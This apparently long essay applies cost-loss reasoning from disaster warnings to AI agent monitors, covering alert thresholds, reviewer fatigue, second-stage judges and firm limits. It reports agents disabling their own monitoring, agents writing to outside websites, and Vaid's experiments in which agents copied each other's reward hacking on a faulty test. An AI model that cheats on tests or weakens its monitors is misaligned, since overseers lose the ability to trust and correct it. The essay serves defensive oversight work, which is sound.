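When the researchers made a false alarm damage trust eight times as much as a missed flood, the best threshold rose. But raising the threshold too far also damages trust, because more floods are missed. The choice of threshold mattered more when forecasts were accurate, which suggests improving the forecasts before adjusting the threshold to protect public trust.

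These simulations assume a cry-wolf effect, so they can't show that one exists. Field evidence could supply realistic values for the changes in trust. *False alarms in flood warnings* (Kotani, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in May, is a study of perceptions, emotions and evacuation after false flood alarms in Kyushu. Two of the model's authors also worked on this study.

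The same effect can change the best threshold for an agent monitor. Suppose a monitor finds 20 runs a month with a 50% chance of harm and 100 runs with a 5% chance. Stopping a run costs $100, and stopping a harmful one prevents a loss of $10,000. Both chances of harm are well above the 1% cost-loss threshold. Suppose also that each false alarm lowers the share of alerts reviewers act on by half a percentage point the next month.

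| | Alert on the 20 strong cases | Alert on all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful runs flagged** | 10 | 15 |
| **False alarms** | 10 | 105 |
| **Net saving if reviewers act on every alert** | $98,000 | $138,000 |
| **Share of alerts that reviewers act on** | 95% | 47.5% |
| **Net saving at that share** | $93,100 | $65,550 |

Sending all 120 alerts saves about $27,500 less a month than sending only the strong ones, because reviewers tire of the alerts and respond less often. If their responses didn't drop off, sending all 120 would be better.

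If the monitor sends only strong alerts, one extra false alarm lowers the next month's response rate by half a percentage point, which costs 0.5% of $98,000, or $490. The unnecessary stop costs another $100, so each false alarm costs about $590 in total. This raises the best threshold from 1% to about 6%, so the monitor would not send alerts for runs with a 5% chance of harm.

The result depends on how quickly reviewers lose interest. If each false alarm lowered the response by less than about 0.3 points, sending all the alerts would still be better. An operator would have to measure this drop before raising the threshold, because guessing too high or too low could cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

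### People who approve an agent's actions

Some of the best evidence comes from people who use coding agents. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Each request works like a warning that is nearly always a false alarm. Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%.

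The company's test with planted commands is more informative because it also shows how attention changed during a session. Paid testers caught far fewer of the dangerous commands than the classifier did. They rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

This measures behavior, and the fall is much steeper than any in the tornado surveys. But it doesn't prove a cry-wolf effect in the strict sense. The testers may have learned that requests were usually harmless, or may just have been tired or bored. Giving two groups equally long sessions, one with many requests and one with few, would help separate these explanations. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. In addition, Anthropic sells the product that did better.

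Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped little in this test. The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. A reviewer who saw only doubtful cases, with an explanation of the risk, might do better.

Many users avoid the requests altogether. By June 2026, half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of those rules effectively allowed any command, so these users no longer saw the requests, rather than seeing and ignoring them. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

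### A resident and a paid reviewer

The average person in the surveys by Lim and colleagues lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years. The surveys show that residents have too little experience to know how often warnings are wrong. A reviewer who handles 300 alerts in an eight-hour day gets 13 of them in about 20 minutes, and can learn in a morning how often alerts are wrong if someone reports how each case turned out.

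Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. If 15% of alerts are correct, a reviewer who did the same would act on about 15% of them. Unless the reviewer could tell which alerts were correct, about 85% of the flagged harmful runs would go ahead. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the reviewer should act on every alert, because the 15% chance that it is correct is well above the 1% needed to justify acting.

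Reviewers of AI agents also have less to gain from responding to an alarm than people under a tornado warning do. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes feels relieved, and its own lives were at stake. When a reviewer spends ten minutes on a harmless run, they have ten minutes less for the rest of the queue, and missing a harmful run mostly hurts other people.

Trained people who have other work to do can also respond less as false alerts increase. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the flying task. Ignoring alerts freed their attention for other work, so a manager who measures only output could mistake this for an improvement.

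Unlike a warning service, an employer can train its reviewers, limit their hours and test them. A monitor that produces only a few serious alerts a day, as OpenAI's did early in 2026, also leaves reviewers time to investigate each one. An operator can't predict from the tornado surveys how a reviewer will behave after the two-hundredth alert of the day, but the experiment on permission requests is a closer guide.

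### Ways to keep people responding

The most direct remedy is to send people fewer alerts by automating the responses that do little harm when they are wrong. Auto mode does this, since the agent can usually recover from a false block without anyone reading an alert. In the example with 120 alerts, the monitor could automatically pause the 100 weaker cases for a second check and send reviewers only the 20 strong ones. If the second check kept the harmful runs paused and released most of the others, the operator would get most of the benefit of the low threshold without wearing out the reviewers.

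According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers toward turning off the checks. Automatic blocks could have the same effect if they often stop legitimate work. The number of users who switch off a monitor, or write rules to get around it, is therefore a useful measure of how many false alarms people will tolerate.

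Showing the probability has the best experimental support, from LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting task and Bolton and Katok's cost-loss game. An agent alert also needs to show the possible loss. A reviewer who sees only "2% chance of harm" may move on, but one who also sees that the harm would cost $10,000 and a pause $50 can tell that pausing is worthwhile. The probability must also be accurate. If reviewers find that alerts marked 50% are right only one time in ten, they will learn to ignore both the number and the alert.

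Explaining each false alarm works better when they are rare. An operator can tell a customer why a monitor stopped their agent, but reviewers won't read 250 explanations at the end of a shift. When false alarms are frequent, grouping them by cause is more practical. If 80 of them came from one backup script that looks like data theft, the operator can fix the rule that flagged it and tell the reviewers about the fix, which also gives them a reason to trust the next alert more.

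Counting near misses separately can make a monitor's record fairer. Mackie uses "near miss" for an event without a warning that could have caused harm but didn't. Agent operators need a slightly different category, for alerts that correctly identified an unauthorized action that did no damage. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, 10 involved damage or would have led to it, 25 were for harmless unauthorized actions, 60 were for legitimate work and 5 came from faults in the monitor. The false alarm ratio is 90% if only the first 10 count as correct, and 65% if the unauthorized actions count too.

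A reviewer who sees only the first figure may conclude that the monitor is nearly useless. But an operator could use the second to make its record look better than it is, as a lenient definition does for the Japan Meteorological Agency's earthquake warnings. Publishing all four counts avoids both problems.

To find out whether any of these remedies work, an operator has to measure what reviewers do, since surveys of their trust may not predict it. In *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009) used radar records for 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities to determine whether each alert was true and whether the aircraft changed course. An agent operator could similarly compare how often and how quickly reviewers respond to true alerts in teams with many false alarms and teams with few.

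Real harmful runs may be too rare for that, so operators will probably also need planted ones, as in Anthropic's test. Planting them at different points in a shift would show when reviewers' attention starts to fall. If reviewers catch 80% of planted cases in the first hour and 40% in the sixth, shorter shifts might prevent more harm than a better monitor.

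## Setting thresholds for a fleet of agents

An operator who knows how well its reviewers perform still has to decide which alerts to respond to. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 1 run in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, the rates Felicia and colleagues measured for their best all-round monitor.

The remaining figures are invented. Each alert pauses a run and costs $5, which covers the lost time and an automatic check that either releases the run or ends it. Stopping a harmful run prevents a $5,000 loss. For now, we assume the check is always right.

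### One day of alerts

At that base rate, the monitor raises an average of 9.5 correct alerts a day and about 5,600 false ones.

| Response to every alert | Daily cost | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | $28,000 | $47,700 | $19,700 |
| **Pause and human review ($30)** | $196,300 | $47,700 | −$148,600 |

Pausing is worthwhile because 0.17% of alerts are correct, which is above the cost-loss ratio of 0.1%. An alert is worth about $8.50 on average, so the operator can afford any response that costs less than that. A $30 review of every alert can't pay for itself, even if the automatic check is useless and the reviewers never make a mistake.

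Pausing runs is useful only if the automatic check is reliable. If the check releases some harmful runs by mistake, it must still stop at least 59% of the harmful runs the monitor catches for the pauses to break even.

### Which changes reverse the decision

The next table changes one input at a time. The second-stage judge is a slower AI model that reconsiders each alert before the run is paused. Its error rates come from the second stage of Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code's auto mode. That stage kept about 89% of the first stage's correct flags and 5% of its false ones. The classifier judges single actions, so a judge of whole runs might do better or worse.

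| Change | Alerts a day | Cost of pauses | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5,609 | $28,000 | $47,700 | $19,700 |
| **Harmful runs ten times rarer** | 5,601 | $28,000 | $4,800 | −$23,200 |
| **Alerts three steps late, halving the preventable loss** | 5,609 | $28,000 | $23,900 | −$4,200 |
| **Second-stage judge added** | 272 | $1,400 | $42,400 | $41,000 |

A tenfold drop in the base rate of harmful runs would make pausing cost more than it saves. The break-even point is about 1 harmful run in 17,000. Late alerts could also make pausing lose money, but only if more than about 82% of catches came three steps late. In the StepShield test, only about 4% came more than three steps after onset.

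The operator could also wait three steps to collect more evidence. Half the preventable loss would have occurred by then, so waiting would beat an immediate pause only if it removed more than 85% of the false alerts. By the CUSUM formula, three more steps remove 78% if each adds 0.5 units of evidence, and 95% if each adds 1 unit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only in the second case.

The judge more than doubles the net saving and would cost only $280 a day, at 5 cents per alert. It also makes pausing worthwhile again when harmful runs are ten times rarer. But it lets through about one more harmful run a day, so if each harmful run did more than about $25,000 of damage, the operator would do better to pause on every first-stage alert.

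Human review also becomes affordable, because each remaining alert is worth about $156. Reviewing all 272 alerts would cost about $8,200 a day, which is worthwhile if the reviewers stop at least 1.6 harmful runs a day that the automatic check would have released.

These results depend on uncertain error rates. The 5.6% false alarm rate is based on only six false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 12%, and pausing costs more than it saves above about 9.5%. The same monitor had much worse error rates on the larger StepShield test set. At those rates, the company would spend $182,000 a day on pauses to prevent $31,000 of losses. An operator should measure false alarms on its own traffic before trusting either result.

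### Choosing a monitor

The same calculation can compare two monitors. *The More the Better* (2026), a study of AI systems that review financial documents, gives the condition under which a more sensitive reviewer is worth its extra false alarms:

**cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > (extra false positive rate ÷ extra recall) × (harmless cases ÷ harmful cases)**

In the StepShield tests, GPT-4.1-mini, the monitor in the example, had 7.4 points higher recall than the o4-mini judge and a 4.7-point higher false-positive rate. With 9,999 harmless runs for every harmful one, the extra recall is worth the extra false alarms only if a miss costs more than about 6,300 times as much as a false alarm. In the example, a miss costs about 1,000 times as much, so switching to o4-mini would raise the net saving from $19,700 to about $39,500, even though it would miss more harmful runs.

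The monitor's price can also matter. At StepShield's average of 12.7 steps per run, the fleet produces 1.27 million steps a day. At the prices Felicia and colleagues report, checking them would cost about $380 a day with GPT-4.1-mini and $510 with o4-mini. Claude Opus 4 would cost about $19,000, slightly more than its pauses would save. These are 2025 models, so an operator would need to recalculate with current prices.

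### From the calculation to a procedure

The operator can start by sorting the agents' actions by how fast they do harm and whether anyone can undo it.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Finishes before an alert can stop it** | editing a project file: log it and keep backups | sending an email: check it first |
| **Slow enough to stop** | deleting thousands of backed-up files: pause on moderate evidence | uploading a customer database: pause on weak evidence |

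Severity also matters. In a review of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A similar scale would help an operator roughly estimate the losses from actions that nobody has yet assessed.

Irreversible actions may be few enough to check in advance. According to Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, Anthropic found that 0.8% of agent actions on its platform were irreversible. In the example, that would be about 10,000 actions a day. A five-second automatic check on each would add half a second to the average run.

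Each response then needs its own threshold. Compared with doing nothing, a $5 pause is worth it above a 0.1% chance of harm, a pause with a human review above 0.7%, and a shutdown that destroys $100 of work above 2%. If several responses are available, the operator should compare each with the next milder one, as in the response ladder for tsunamis and agents.

The threshold also has to be set for the unit that the response affects, such as a single tool call or a whole run. *Pre-Crime for Agents* tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to leak information. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set one threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of harmless tool calls. In runs of 20 calls, that threshold could interrupt 64% of harmless runs if the flags were independent, or only 5% if they all fell in the same runs. The flags did cluster,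 so the per-call rate was not enough to work out how many harmless runs would stop. A stricter threshold, set per run, caught only 26% of leaking runs by their first leak.

Some operators may prefer to fix a false alarm rate and catch as much as they can within it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes this method and the alternative of stating benefits and harms. It also warns that a limit on the overall rate doesn't protect every group. If 90% of runs are coding tasks with a 0.5% false alarm rate and 10% are finance tasks with a 5.5% rate, the overall rate is 1%, but the finance team is interrupted eleven times as often per run as the coding team.

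The next step is to compare the expected alerts with the time reviewers have. If a $30 review takes half an hour, reviewing all 5,609 alerts in the example would take about 350 people working eight-hour days. With the second-stage judge, it would take 17 people. A team of five could review 80 alerts a day and would have to leave the rest to the automatic check.

Overloading the team would also lower its accuracy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) accounts for this when setting the threshold by simulating a reviewer who misses more dangerous actions as the load rises. An operator would need to replace the simulated fatigue curve with real reviewers' results on planted cases.

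The operator should then publish its hits, misses and false alarms, as the Japan Meteorological Agency does for earthquakes. The record should state how many runs the monitor watched, what counted as a correct alert, and how the operator looked for misses. In the example, a report that listed only alerts would leave out most of the about 168 harmful runs the monitor misses each year. AI companies are still working out how to report such cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged not disclosing an incident in which its agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior.

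Finally, the operator has to repeat the work whenever the agents' model or the monitor changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for very long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole run. Changing a monitor can also make it worse in some cases. When Anthropic strengthened its auto mode classifier, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

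### How agents differ from earthquakes and floods

The most useful difference between agents and other hazards is that an operator can stop an agent while investigating an alert. Minson and colleagues point out that earthquake warnings leave no time for people to approve an alert. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can pause a session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if the alert was false. Acting early is therefore less disruptive than it is for most hazards.

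But a pause is cheap only if the software supports it. OpenAI's guide for outside developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews actions only after the agent issues them and has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. If each alert in the example destroyed $100 of work instead of costing $5, the day's alerts would cost $561,000 to prevent $47,700 of losses.

An operator can also replay an agent's run, while seismologists can replay only recorded data. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. However, an agent may make different choices in a replay, so a replay without misbehavior doesn't prove that a safeguard would have worked in the original run.

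Changes in the base rate cause more trouble in monitoring agents than in earthquake warning. In Minson and colleagues' model, false alerts come from real earthquakes that shake less than expected. A region with half as many earthquakes has half as many false alerts, and the best threshold stays the same. But false alerts about agents mostly come from harmless runs. If a new model misbehaves half as often, the number of false alerts hardly changes, so each alert becomes less valuable.

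An operator would not notice such a change from the total number of alerts, but might from the number of confirmed harmful runs. If harmful runs became ten times rarer, confirmed ones would fall from about ten a day to one, which the operator would notice within days. But that number would also fall if the new model misbehaved in ways the monitor couldn't recognize. Only planted tests and random checks of unflagged runs could distinguish a safer model from a less effective monitor.

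Extreme losses are also harder to estimate for agents than for floods. Suppose 1 harmful run in 1,000 costs $10 million and the rest cost $5,000. The $10 million losses triple the average loss and lower the threshold for a pause from 0.1% to 0.03%. Yet there is a 61% chance that an operator's records of 500 harmful runs would include no $10 million loss. A flood service has a similar problem with very rare floods, but it knows the height of the land and the value of the houses on it.

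AI agents can interfere with the systems that monitor them, unlike a geological fault, which can't interfere with the seismometers that measure it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An operator should therefore treat missing data from a monitor as a reason to investigate.

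### When agents copy one another

The calculation so far treats each run as a separate case, but agents that share their work can pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

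In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and results varied among other models. For one of these, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases.

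In one experiment, detecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Those agents had learned a method that passed the test, even though it was labeled unacceptable in the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Some of that gap may come from differences between problems, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its neighbors to cheat too. The experiments that changed only what the record showed are stronger evidence that agents copy one another.

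These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the cheating did not last there.

Copying would make harmful runs arrive in clusters. Suppose the company's harmful runs come in one burst of 300 every 30 days instead of 10 each day. The monitor's alerts would rise only from 5,600 on a quiet day to about 5,870 on the day of the burst. An operator could easily mistake that 5% rise for ordinary variation, especially if false alarms also come in clusters, as they would if a software update made hundreds of harmless runs look suspicious. With the second-stage judge, alerts would nearly double, from about 264 to 517.

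Misses would cluster too. If the monitor missed 4.6% of harmful runs independently, it would almost never miss ten in a row. But if all ten agents copied one method, it might miss the whole group about once in 22 outbreaks, even though its average recall would still be 95.4%.

Once the operator confirms that a run is harmful, it should lower the threshold for every connected run. If 5% of the connected runs were also harmful, far below the 44% in Vaid's networks, even a connected run that the monitor had not flagged would have about a 0.26% chance of being harmful. That is above the 0.1% threshold, so the operator should pause the whole group.

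An operator can interrupt a cluster of incidents among agents, whereas seismologists can't interrupt an aftershock sequence. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. Claude Code's auto mode runs a check when one agent hands work to another and again when the result comes back, although the second check only attaches a warning. Removing a rejected cheat from the shared record might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

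### When a loss is too large to average

Some harms may be too severe to judge by average loss. An average is useful to a company that can absorb a $5,000 loss many times, but not to one that a single catastrophe would destroy, or to the outsiders it would harm. On this view, an operator should identify the actions that could cause such harm and forbid them regardless of the monitor's score.

This objection is partly right. If an action could cause a $1 billion loss and a pause costs $5, the cost-loss rule puts the threshold at a risk of 1 in 200 million. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below that level, an operator would need records of about 600 million similar actions with no catastrophe. A low score from any realistic monitor therefore couldn't justify letting the action through. The loss estimate is also easy to manipulate, since a manager who wants the action to go ahead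 can write $1 million instead of $1 billion.

Firm limits are harder to argue away. Auto mode has a version of these, which Anthropic calls hard denies. Under these rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send this material has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can also add their own rules.

Firm limits still need thresholds because a classifier has to recognize the forbidden action. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of artificial data leaks. Withholding the agent's network access or passwords is more reliable because it doesn't depend on detection, but it also prevents legitimate uses.

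Limiting the miss rate is a compromise between the two approaches. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets a monitor's threshold to keep that rate below a chosen level and accepts the extra false alarms. This avoids having to quantify the harm. But with 10 harmful runs a day, even a 1% miss rate would let through about 36 a year, which is too many if any one of them could be catastrophic.

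Somebody also has to choose what to forbid. Banning all 10,000 irreversible actions a day in the example would stop agents from sending ordinary emails. If each action were worth $10 to the company, the ban would cost $100,000 a day. Allowing agents to send emails but not to control a power station means comparing what each permission is worth with the harm it could do, even if nobody writes down a probability.

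If a single failure of an action would be unrecoverable, the operator should withhold permission for that action and require several people to agree before anyone restores it. For most actions, the company and its customers could recover from the harm. Banning these would usually cost more than it saved, so the cost-loss rule is the better guide.
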